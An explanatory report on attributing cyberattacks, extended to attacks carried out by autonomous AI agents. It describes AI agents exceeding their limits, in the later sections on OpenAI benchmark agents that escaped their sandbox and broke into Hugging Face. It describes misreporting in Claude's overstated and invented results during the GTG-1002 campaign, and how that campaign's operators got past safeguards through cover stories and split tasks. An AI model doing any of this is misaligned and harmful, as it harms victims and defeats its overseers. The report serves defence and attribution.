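# Attributing Attacks by Autonomous AI Agents, and Whether to Plan for AI as an Enemy

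## How attacks are attributed, and what a defender assumes about the attacker

In computer security, attribution means working out who or what is responsible for an attack, and how confident to be in that answer. Prosecutors need it before they can charge anyone, and governments need it before they impose sanctions or retaliate. Victims often need at least a partial answer to get an intruder out. The work is slow because attackers route their traffic through other people's computers, borrow each other's programs and sometimes plant evidence. Investigators have only the traces of the attack and whatever spies and informants can add.

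Since 2025, some attackers have used AI agents to do much of their work. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can take many steps without a person directing each one. It can search a network for weaknesses, write code to exploit one and copy out the data it finds. Investigators developed their attribution methods for human attackers, so this section describes those methods first.

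### Four questions

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin distinguishes three things an attack can be attributed to: a machine, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. In his example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen and member of a Russian crime group, has hijacked her computer from Greece. The head of that group is a close friend of a senior officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Two weeks earlier, the officer complained to him over dinner about some activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco, but neither of them mentioned hacking.

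According to Lin, whether the culprit is Karen's computer, George, the crime group or Russia depends on what the person asking wants to do. Blocking the traffic requires identifying only the machine, while an arrest requires identifying George. Sanctions against Russia would require a judgement, not found in any log file, about what that dinner conversation amounted to.

Investigators also study the attacker's software separately, so they have four questions to answer: which machine, which software, which operator (the person or group that set the attack running) and which sponsor (the state or organisation on whose behalf the operator acted). *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), the standard academic account, instead divides the work into three levels: technical (how did the intrusion happen?), operational (what was its overall design, and what sort of attacker fits?) and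 strategic (who is responsible, and why?). Rid and Buchanan observe that uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the strategic. An analyst can often establish how an intruder got in from the forensic traces alone, but any statement about motive rests on hypotheses and a good deal of judgement.

### The evidence for each

Tracing a machine starts with network addresses. In Lin's example, logs in San Francisco contain the address of Karen's computer, a lookup service places that address in Arkansas, and a subpoena to the internet provider may produce Karen's name. The subpoena may fail because providers delete logs and sometimes share one address among many customers. With a warrant, investigators can then search Karen's computer and perhaps find malware that regularly contacts an address in Greece. To continue there, they need either help from the Greek police or a way to break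 in themselves. Anonymity tools such as Tor, which relays traffic through many computers around the world, make each step harder. Defenders can also prepare by setting up a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts intruders and records what they do, or by placing sensors in networks that an adversary is likely to use. According to Lin, such sensors reportedly helped the United States attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea.

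For software, the main evidence is reused code. Attackers reuse code for the same reasons other programmers do, so a match on a tool that anyone can download is very weak evidence, while a match on rare code is much stronger. Researchers were reasonably sure that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared key modules and almost nobody else had the code.

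Operators give themselves away through habits and mistakes, and Rid and Buchanan describe several examples. When the United States indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, prosecutors noted that the hackers' control infrastructure went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. The developers of a spying tool called Careto left Spanish slang in its file names and Spanish language settings on the machines where they built it. The man who ran the drug market Silk Road advertised it under a username he had used years earlier in a post containing his real email address. A researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike used registration records to connect the handle "cpyy" to a named person, and photographs in an online album to connect that person to a Chinese army building in Shanghai. Other leading firms are more sceptical of this kind of research into personas. Rid and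 Buchanan warn that working hours and language are easy to fake, though investigators routinely use them to support conclusions they have reached in other ways.

Evidence about the sponsor is the least technical. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, and stolen military plans suggest an intelligence agency. The resources an attack required also help identify its sponsor. Stuxnet used four or five zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not know about or has not fixed), and its developers must have tested it on centrifuges of the Iranian type, which rules out nearly everyone except a few governments. The most valuable evidence usually comes from outside the victim's network. Moonlight Maze was a large theft of US government data that came to light in 1998. The Defense Department could attribute it to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after combining the forensic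 traces with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of particular buildings, which it checked for recently installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan conclude that states with strong intelligence services will attribute sophisticated attacks better than even very capable companies can.

### Stating confidence

Attribution is rarely certain, so analysts need an agreed way to say how sure they are. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets the rules for US intelligence agencies and ties phrases to ranges of probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95% and "almost certain" 95 to 99%, with matching terms for the lower half of the scale.

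Confidence is a separate scale that measures how good the sources are, how many gaps remain, and how much the judgement depends on assumptions. An analyst might think it likely that a certain group was responsible but have low confidence because the judgement depends entirely on one log file. Under the directive, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that assessments combining the two confused senior officials. Security firms have borrowed the vocabulary. For Sophos, high confidence means, among other things, that its analysts have considered alternatives and found little potential for deception.

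### How far a clue should move the conclusion

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, describes how much a piece of evidence ought to change a belief. In words, the probability that a suspect did it, given a clue, depends on how probable that was before the clue turned up, and on how much more often such a clue would appear if the suspect did it than if somebody else did. Writing $A$ for "group A did it" and $E$ for the clue:

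$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(E \mid A)\,P(A) + P(E \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}$$

Suppose an analyst starts by giving group A a 20% chance of being responsible for an attack, then finds code familiar from group A's earlier attacks. Suppose such code would turn up in 80% of group A's attacks but, because it has never leaked, in only 2% of attacks by anyone else. The probability that group A is responsible rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.016), or 91%.

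The result changes if a security firm published the code two years ago and there is a 50% chance that any other attacker would have copied it to shift the blame. Finding the same code in the malware then raises the probability that group A is guilty from 20% to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.40), or 29%. The clue can even make group A's guilt less likely. If group A usually strips out its own trademark code, so that the clue would appear only 30% of the time when the group is guilty, the probability falls to 13%, below the initial 20%.

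The strength of the evidence against group A depends on how likely somebody else would be to leave the same clues, which an investigator who asks only whether the attack looks like group A never estimates. That likelihood depends on motive as well as how easy the clues are to forge, since even an easy forgery needs a forger who wants group A to take the blame. In SC Media's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*, Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security firm Mandiant, suggests that states hold back from false flags (evidence planted to make an attack look like someone else's work) because they don't want everyone else doing it too. If he is right, forgeries are rarer than their ease would suggest, and clues are somewhat stronger evidence. But clues planted by the same forger are not independent, so five of them deserve little more weight than one.

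Rid and Buchanan hold that no technical routine can quantify attribution, and they warn that "abstraction can conceal a lack of insight." The inputs in the example above are made up, and real ones would be guesses, but the rule is still useful for showing which guess matters most.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware began wiping computers that supported the Games. Wireless internet reportedly failed for journalists at the site, and the Olympic website went down, so people could not print their tickets. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer and soon found evidence in it pointing to at least three different culprits.

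Much of that evidence suggested North Korea, specifically the Lazarus Group and its offshoot Bluenoroff, which had earlier attacked a bank in Bangladesh. Talos, the threat research team of the network company Cisco, noted that Olympic Destroyer looked for a file called evtchk.txt, while the bank malware had used the name evtchk.bat. Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the part that destroyed data, overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as Bluenoroff's did. But both details were public. CyberScoop's *Winter Olympics hack shows how advanced groups can fake attribution* reports that the defence company BAE Systems presented the file names at a conference in 2016.

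Some evidence pointed to China too. The firm Intezer found that 18.5% of the code matched a password-stealing tool used by a Chinese group, APT3, though that tool was built on Mimikatz, a program that anyone can download. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had seen only in the malware of another Chinese group, APT10. Other features resembled NotPetya, the malware that spread out of Ukraine in June 2017. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* argues that an analyst who accepts weak enough similarities can build a neat case against North Korea, China or Russia. Talos declined to choose between the three countries.

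The strongest clue pointing to North Korea was also the one that analysts could prove false. Microsoft's standard tools for building Windows programs write a small hidden record, called the Rich header, into the program file. It lists the tools and versions used to build the program. Analysts at the security firm Kaspersky found that the header in the Olympic wiper was identical to one in a Bluenoroff sample. Taken at face value, the match meant that the same people had built both programs on the same setup.

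So the analysts checked the header against the program it was supposed to describe. The header listed Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft toolset. The program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and its start-up code was of a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the analysts built nearly identical code with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header. Somebody had copied the header across from the Bluenoroff file. Kaspersky also found another copy of the wiper, without the 60-minute delay before shutdown and with a header that looked genuine. Its analysts suspected that the attackers had built this copy in a hurry just after the attack and forgotten the disguise. (The build time in the file is 10:42, apparently GMT, which is about the minute at which prosecutors later said the wiper was launched, so "just after" may be slightly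 off.)

A real header match would have been strong evidence that Lazarus carried out the attack. By Bayes' rule, the forged match was evidence that it did not, because a forgery is hard to explain if Lazarus was responsible, unless it was a double bluff. The forgery did not identify who made it. In March 2018, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* described attribution as an open question, while noting that the attackers' choices of hosting and privacy services matched earlier choices by Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group.

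The public answer came in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, when a US grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020). Prosecutors accuse two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. The alleged motive is the ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag, after the exposure of a state doping programme. The indictment also alleges that the group studied samples of Lazarus malware in the months before the attack to imitate them, and that soon after launching the wiper its members logged into a server in Moscow to look for news of the results. Nobody could have learned either from the wiper alone. The charges remain accusations, and US law presumes all six innocent unless a court convicts them.

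When the charges became public, the UK government published its own finding in *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020). Its National Cyber Security Centre assessed "with high confidence" that the same unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible. This assessment combines a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, which US analysts have to avoid.

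### What a defender assumes

Defenders cannot wait two and a half years to learn who attacked them, so they work from a threat model, a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, can do and will not do. A useful threat model covers what is worth protecting, who might attack it, what access they would start with, how much skill, money and time they have, and which people and systems the defender trusts. The savings tend to come from the assumptions about what an attacker will not do. A hospital might assume that its attackers are criminals who want a ransom, that they can buy stolen passwords, and that they will not waste a zero-day on a hospital.

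This hospital is planning around intentions, preparing for the attackers it thinks would want to harm it. The alternative is to plan around capabilities and prepare for what an attacker could do, whether or not anyone seems to want to. Planning around intentions is cheaper and lets a defender concentrate its efforts, but it goes wrong when the defender misjudges a motive, the motive changes, or the harm was meant for someone else.

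NotPetya shows how a defender can be misled by reasoning from an attacker's likely intentions. The U.S. Department of Justice attributes the malware to the same GRU unit, which allegedly aimed it at Ukrainian organisations on the eve of a national holiday. It spread through connected networks to Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania with two hospitals, which lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery computer systems for about a week. A planner at Heritage Valley could reasonably have concluded that Russian military intelligence had no reason to attack hospitals in Pennsylvania. The malware was also disguised as ransomware, with a demand for $300 in bitcoin, but the attackers had no way to restore the files. A victim who assumed they had a criminal's usual intentions would have paid without getting the files back.

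Planning by capability avoids these mistakes and does not require the defender to know who is attacking. But it sets no clear limit on which threats to prepare for. Many parties could seriously harm a hospital, and it cannot afford to prepare for all of them. A country that treats every capable neighbour as a threat also gives its neighbours reason to do the same.

"Assume breach" applies the capability approach inside the defender's own network. It means designing and running the network as though an intruder has already got in. The defender gives each account only the access it needs, separates systems so that losing one does not mean losing all of them, watches for odd behaviour inside the network as well as at its edge, and rehearses recovery. According to the indictment, the Olympic attackers were inside the network of one of the Games' technology suppliers by about 21 December 2017,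 seven weeks before the ceremony. They took passwords from more than 16,000 of its computers and servers, and gained control of an administrator's account for a section of the network. With the attackers already inside, the outcome depended on how far a stolen account could reach and how fast the staff could recover. The UK government credits administrators who isolated the malware and replaced affected machines with preventing worse disruption.

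### What agents add

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) argues that cybersecurity has always assumed a human adversary, and that this assumption shaped the way investigators attribute attacks by recognising patterns of behaviour. AI agents complicate the four questions in two ways.

When an AI agent carries out an attack, investigators have more to identify, because behind the malware and commands are a model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, returns results to it and controls how its commands run. Much of the evidence that used to describe the operator may now describe the model and harness instead. An agent doesn't need breaks, so the timing of its activity may not reveal its operator's working hours. Its variable names and the language of its comments may reflect its training more than its operator's nationality. The skill shown in the attack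 may not be the operator's either, which weakens the argument that narrowed the suspects for Stuxnet, where the difficulty of the attack ruled out almost everybody. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect that states with few skilled hackers will increasingly be able to mount sophisticated intrusions by pairing a handful of operators with powerful agents. They also warn of false signals that machines generate without anyone planting them.

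Even if an investigator identifies the model used in an attack (a later section covers honeypot experiments that test how well this can work), the operator is still unknown, because a popular model has many users. If a company runs the model, it may have account records that lead to the operator. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, in which case no company has such records. The number of agents also doesn't show how many people are involved. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million agent accounts.

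The other change is that investigators must now consider whether anybody intended the attack at all, a question they could once mostly ignore. Accidents have always been a possibility. Lin lists telling malicious behaviour from accidental behaviour as one of the goals of attribution, and Rid and Buchanan note that intruders sometimes break things by mistake while exploring a network, though those intruders still meant to be there. Lin adds that some behaviour is so likely to be deliberate that investigators presume malice. Stolen passwords and a hidden route out of the network would normally qualify, because ordinary software faults do not produce them.

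An agent pursuing some other task can produce both, as happened in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the formula above, the probability of such evidence when no person intended an attack used to be close to zero, and it no longer is. Testing the possibility that no one intended an attack requires a record of what the operator asked the agent to do, which the older methods rarely needed. The victim will seldom have this record. If anyone kept it, it will be in the harness's logs or with the company that runs the model.

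## What the model's provider can see: the 2025 spying campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, noticed somebody using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic could notice this because it was the model's provider, which meant that it ran the model and could see the accounts and requests that used it. It therefore had a record of the intruders' instructions to the agent, which the victims did not. Almost everything the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

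### The campaign

Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group's operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They built a harness that connected Claude Code to standard security tools such as network scanners and password crackers, most of them open source. The harness broke each intrusion into small jobs, such as testing whether a password worked. Claude received them one at a time, and each looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were doing defensive testing.

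The cover story worked long enough for the attacks to begin. Anthropic says only that it eventually detected them because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and coordinating with the authorities.

Anthropic gives two examples of how Claude and the operators divided the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw that let outsiders send requests through one of the target's servers, and writing and using code to exploit it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours in a victim's database, where it copied password records, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. A person spent five to twenty minutes, mostly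 deciding what to keep. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

Most of the intrusions seem to have failed. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successes and found that Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made up data. Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check what it told them. Investigators have to do the same, because the session logs contain these false claims and a provider that relied on the logs alone would count too many break-ins.

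### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the operation's tempo, request volume and patterns of activity. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second in its public summary and corrected the figure the next day. Claude also took in a lot of data relative to the text it produced, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

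Several requests a second rule out a person typing each instruction, but they are much weaker evidence for a particular percentage. It is also unclear what the 80 to 90% measures, because Anthropic applies it in different places to tactical operations, total effort and the whole campaign. Measured by time, the human share in the two examples above is lower than the remaining 10 to 20%. It is about 3 to 5% if the short reviews went with the short runs and the long reviews with the long ones.

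Anthropic also couldn't measure how long people spent on work it couldn't see, such as writing the harness, choosing targets and checking whether Claude's results were real. The logs are good evidence that Claude carried out long stretches of these intrusions between human approvals, but the percentage is probably best treated as a rough guess.

### What a provider has that a victim lacks

A victim of GTG-1002 might have found scans from an unfamiliar address, a login with a valid password and an account that nobody remembered creating. The victim would have had to infer from these that an AI agent was involved, whereas Anthropic knew which model was acting because the requests were in its records.

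A provider typically also has each account's email address and payment details, and the network addresses users connect from. Any of these may be false or stolen, but operators make mistakes with them, as the man behind Silk Road did with his email address. Anthropic could also compare accounts and see one group targeting about 30 organisations, while each victim would have seen only its own intrusion.

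The operators' instructions to the model, or prompts, are direct evidence of whether anyone intended the attack. In this case people picked the targets and approved the theft of data, so nobody could blame the intrusions on an agent straying from its instructions. The prompts still need careful reading, because the operators were lying to Claude about who they were and may well have realised that Anthropic could read what they typed.

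Timing may be more useful to a provider than to a victim, because a provider may be able to identify the moments when a person stepped in. If each of the 30 targets involved four to six human decisions, Anthropic's logs would contain 120 to 180 of them, which is probably enough to show whether the operators kept office hours, and in which time zone. US prosecutors used the same sort of evidence against the Chinese army officers in 2014, and the operators could have faked it just as easily here. Anthropic has not said whether it looked for such a pattern.

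### The attribution to China

In its public summary, Anthropic assesses "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, without giving a probability. The full report presents the attribution as a fact. Neither document gives the evidence for it. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and it found signs that the operators passed their access to other teams once the first intrusions had served their purpose. These details, like the choice of targets, suggest a state more than a criminal gang, but they don't point to China. The evidence that does is presumably in the account records or came from outside the company.

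The group's professionalism is also weaker evidence than it seemed at the time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By the time it was published that September, the company's investigators had concluded that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation. One case, CyberScoop notes, was an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. An investigator who traces a capable attack to China therefore has less reason than before to assume that the state ordered it.

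Anthropic cites no second source for GTG-1002, but it explains its reasoning better in one of the newer cases, a spying operation it calls GTG-20006. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz". The targets included Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, and the group tampered with hotel wifi systems to send malware to guests' devices. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reports that link the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments connect to Russian intelligence. Microsoft had already described the hotel wifi technique in July 2026. Microsoft and Anthropic could each see things the other could not, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either company's claim alone.

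### Doubts about the report

Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical details, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers and the tools that ran on them, that let other organisations search their own logs for the same intruder. Government agencies had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese spying campaigns. Without indicators for GTG-1002, Murray argued, nobody could check whether they too had been a victim.

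A commenter on *AI as Cyberattacker* (Schneier, 2025) suggested that there was perhaps little to share, because the attackers had mostly used open-source tools rather than custom malware. That explanation covers the tools but not the attackers' computers. According to Anthropic, the operators ran commands on dedicated machines and made exploited servers call back to confirm that an attack had worked. A list of those machines' addresses would have been useful to defenders for at least a few weeks. Anthropic may have had reasons to withhold it, such as a continuing investigation, but it didn't give any. It did share information privately with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations.

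Murray also reported that many in the security industry thought Claude's role was unclear, and he doubted that the attackers could have made Claude Code work more reliably than it does for everyone else. But Anthropic described an unreliable tool that invented results, and Murray himself suggested this as an explanation for the low success rate.

Later evidence has made the basic claim more plausible, though it is still Anthropic's account of its own logs. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that AI had executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations it described, and that the method GTG-1002 used had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by frameworks such as PentAGI that anyone can download.

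Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story. It sells Claude to security teams, and the 2025 report ends by recommending that they use AI for defence. One commenter on Schneier's post relayed the charge of "marketing hype". A company that only wanted to look good might not have announced that its product had broken into government agencies, and another commenter concluded that organisations should block AI providers altogether. But a reputation for dangerous ability can also help sell a product. The passages about fabricated results are harder to explain as advertising. There seems to be little reason to doubt that the campaign happened, and more reason to doubt the parts of the report that make the model look capable or that nobody else can check, especially the percentage.

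Some who took the report seriously made claims that went beyond its evidence. In Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*, Chris Krebs, a former head of the US government's main cybersecurity agency, found it chilling that other companies' models were "likely being similarly abused". Anthropic had made the same guess, but acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used.

Anthropic has since published more. Its September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise, the names of particular pieces of malware and some of the operators' handles. According to the broadcaster WDBO, it also contains snippets of malicious code and prompts. Outsiders can compare these with their own records, which they could not do for GTG-1002.

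### Where the provider's view ends

Anthropic could investigate GTG-1002 because the group rented access to Claude. An open-weight model has no provider to keep records, and some criminal campaigns of 2026, covered in a later section, used such models. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to hacking, found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. That count cannot include attackers who had moved to open-weight models, who may include the most careful ones.

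When attackers use a stolen account, the provider has only part of the usual evidence about who they are. In one of the 2026 cases, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole API keys, the codes that let a program use a model and bill a customer's account. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account and payment details would have led to the key's owner, but the provider still had the prompts and their timing, which can reveal an operator who works on personal projects between attacks.

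Attackers can also split their work among several providers so that no provider sees much of it. GTG-1002 had already split its intrusions into harmless-looking jobs within Anthropic's service, and Anthropic caught it only because the activity went on for so long.

### Identifying agents in advance

A victim who finds suspicious activity in a log usually can't tell which provider to ask, or whether there is one. Some researchers would solve this by having agents carry identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, with attached information that others can look up. They think IDs are most warranted for systems that can have a large effect on the world, for instance by making payments or contacting people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an earlier paper by Chan and others, describes an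 identifier that connects an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that offers it to users (the deployer).

Suppose an agent deletes thousands of orders from a hospital supplier's website. When the user started the agent, its deployer gave the session an ID and recorded the user's account. The agent sent the ID with each request, and the supplier's website logged it. The supplier can report the ID to the deployer, which looks up the account and stops the agent. If the supplier wants to sue, a court can order the deployer to name the account holder. The supplier needs to know who the user is only if something goes wrong.

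Each step depends on somebody having kept honest records. The last step fails if the account is under a false name, and a copied ID points to the wrong person from the start. An ID also shows only whose agent acted, so finding out whether the user wanted those orders deleted would still require the prompts.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which Chan also co-wrote, compares an agent's ID to the number an operating system gives each running program so that it can stop one program without shutting down the computer. Network addresses work less well because they may not reliably identify a single instance of an agent. The paper also notes that attackers could use IDs to find and target particular agents and their users.

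### Signed web traffic

An ID that anybody can copy is weak evidence. Web crawlers already identify themselves with a line of text in each request, but any program can send the same line. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026) propose a way to prevent such copying. Their proposal is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

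Their method uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The company behind an agent keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address. A website that receives the request fetches the public key and checks the signature, which nobody without the private key could have produced. The website can then recognise the agent on later visits, set limits for it or block it.

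Meunier and Major caution that a valid signature shows only that a holder of one of the published keys signed the message. It does not establish "who operates the Agent, whether the Agent is benign", or whether the request was authorised. To protect privacy, they advise against keys that identify a particular person, so the signature will normally lead only to a provider, and an investigator will then need that provider to share its account records.

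An investigator also needs to know which parts of a request the agent signed. The minimum signature covers the name of the website and the agent's web address, but not the page requested or the data sent. Somebody who intercepts a signed request can attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. A log entry with a valid minimum signature is therefore weak evidence that the agent's owner sent that particular request. Agents can also sign the rest of the request, though this takes extra work, and those that move money or delete data probably should.

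### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to connect an agent to the person it acts for. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could do this. Each agent would have an identity separate from any human's. Records would connect it to the user who gave it authority, and logs would list its actions under its own name. They also asked for ideas on non-repudiation, which means that someone who authorised an action can't credibly deny having done so later.

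Many people give an agent their own password, according to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. If the agent then copies a confidential file, the log records it under the employee's name, and an investigator starts with the wrong suspect. Others give the agent an API key, which anyone with a copy can use. NIST wants agents to have their own credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them, and says companies could do much of this with existing standards. This is harder with agents that members of the public run, because a company has little control over how those agents identify themselves and may not be able to tell them from people.

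None of this had produced a finished guide by late 2026. The February paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the listing for a conference session on 10 November. The listing still described the demonstration project as planned. A second blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), had come out two weeks earlier. The US government has the same problem with its own agents. In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa called for them to have digital IDs and said the government had no unified system for this across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said in November 2025 that it was too early to tell whether any proposed scheme would work at scale.

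### Attackers who don't carry an identifier

One objection to all of these schemes is that attackers will not use them, and for GTG-1002 that looks right. Claude chose its actions on Anthropic's side, but the attackers' own machines carried out the commands, so the scans and logins that reached the victims never passed through Anthropic. Anthropic could not have signed them, and the attackers were very unlikely to do so themselves. NIST's project would not have helped to trace them either, because its first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol "targets honest clients" and that an agent can abandon one web address and set up another.

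A missing signature might still be a warning sign if honest agents always signed. Suppose that 1% of the automated requests to a website are hostile and none of those are signed. If 95% of the harmless requests are also unsigned, then by Bayes' rule a missing signature raises the probability that a request is hostile from 1% to only about 1.05%. If just 10% of the harmless requests were unsigned, the probability would rise to about 9%. Most web requests today are unsigned, and Meunier and Major say that a website's operator can infer nothing from a missing signature.

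Websites could speed up adoption by refusing agents without an ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that this is feasible for services that deal only with agents, and harder for those that also serve people. On a website that admits both, an attacker's agent can pretend to be a person. It can also steal a legitimate agent's key and sign with it. The signature is then a false flag, and a more convincing one than the forged header in Olympic Destroyer, because investigators will have learned to trust signatures. Meunier and Major's draft includes no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The owner can remove it from the published list, but some websites will keep accepting it until they refresh their copy.

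Better agent identity might have done more to stop GTG-1002 than to trace it. Claude collected credentials from the victims' systems and tried them on one service after another. NIST recommends short-lived credentials, and credentials that work only if the holder can prove they have a matching private key. No one could use a stolen credential of the second kind without the key.

The objection is weaker when nobody meant to attack anyone. An operator who gives an agent an ordinary task has no reason to remove its identifier, and if the agent does damage, a victim could use the identifier to trace the operator within hours. Tracing would fail if the agent bypassed the software that signs its requests or logged in with somebody else's credentials. The company traced this way would also have to check its logs promptly, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the July 2026 intrusion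 at Hugging Face.

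## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which no person ordered

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well two of its models could hack. Nobody at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI both provided the models and operated the agents, so it had their instructions, logs and written reasoning. OpenAI still took a week after the intrusion ended to recognise that the attackers were its own agents.

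The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a particular flaw in a test program. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they escaped their isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day in supporting software. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. According to that timeline, the only customer content the intruder reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, CyberGym.

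### What Hugging Face could work out alone

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had reported the attack to law enforcement and was fairly sure that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out from start to finish. It did not know whose agents they were, and described the model behind them as "still not known".

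Hugging Face had better evidence than victims usually have. The agents had used somebody else's cloud sandbox, outside Hugging Face's network, as a base for the attack. While shutting the intrusion down, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them with the company's records. The disclosure mentions more than 17,000 logged events, and the later timeline reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. The daily count peaked at 7,677 on Saturday 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

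It was fairly easy to tell from the logs that the intruder was not a person at a keyboard. In *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, Evron lists the signs that the responders described to a meeting of several hundred security leaders. The intruder ran many operations at once, at high speed, took routes no human would take, and followed brilliant attacks with very basic ones. Comments in the logs read like an agent's reasoning. The responders saw no motive beyond the task, and they found text from a benchmark throughout the traces.

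In hindsight, the benchmark text was the best clue to what was going on. ExploitGym is public, so the text could not have identified OpenAI, but it would have narrowed the suspects to people who test AI models on hacking. That list is short if the model must also be very capable. Hugging Face came close to this conclusion on 16 July, when it said the agents seemed to be running on a harness built for security research. It did not mention a benchmark, either because it had not yet understood the text or because it preferred not to publish it.

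### What it guessed wrongly

Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, and OpenAI itself had reduced the safeguards for the test. Hugging Face had considered two other possibilities, a hosted model that somebody had "jailbroken" (tricked into ignoring its safety rules) and an open-weight model with no restrictions. An analyst who applied Bayes' rule to those two options couldn't have reached the right answer, however well they weighed the evidence, because neither option was correct. Comparing the traces with those of known models wouldn't have identified the model either, since nobody outside OpenAI had samples of its behaviour.

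Hugging Face also assumed that people were behind the attack. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as believing that the company had caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". He seems to have thought that a criminal or spying group had sent agents in first and planned to take over later. The article came out on 20 July, the day the two companies discovered what had really happened.

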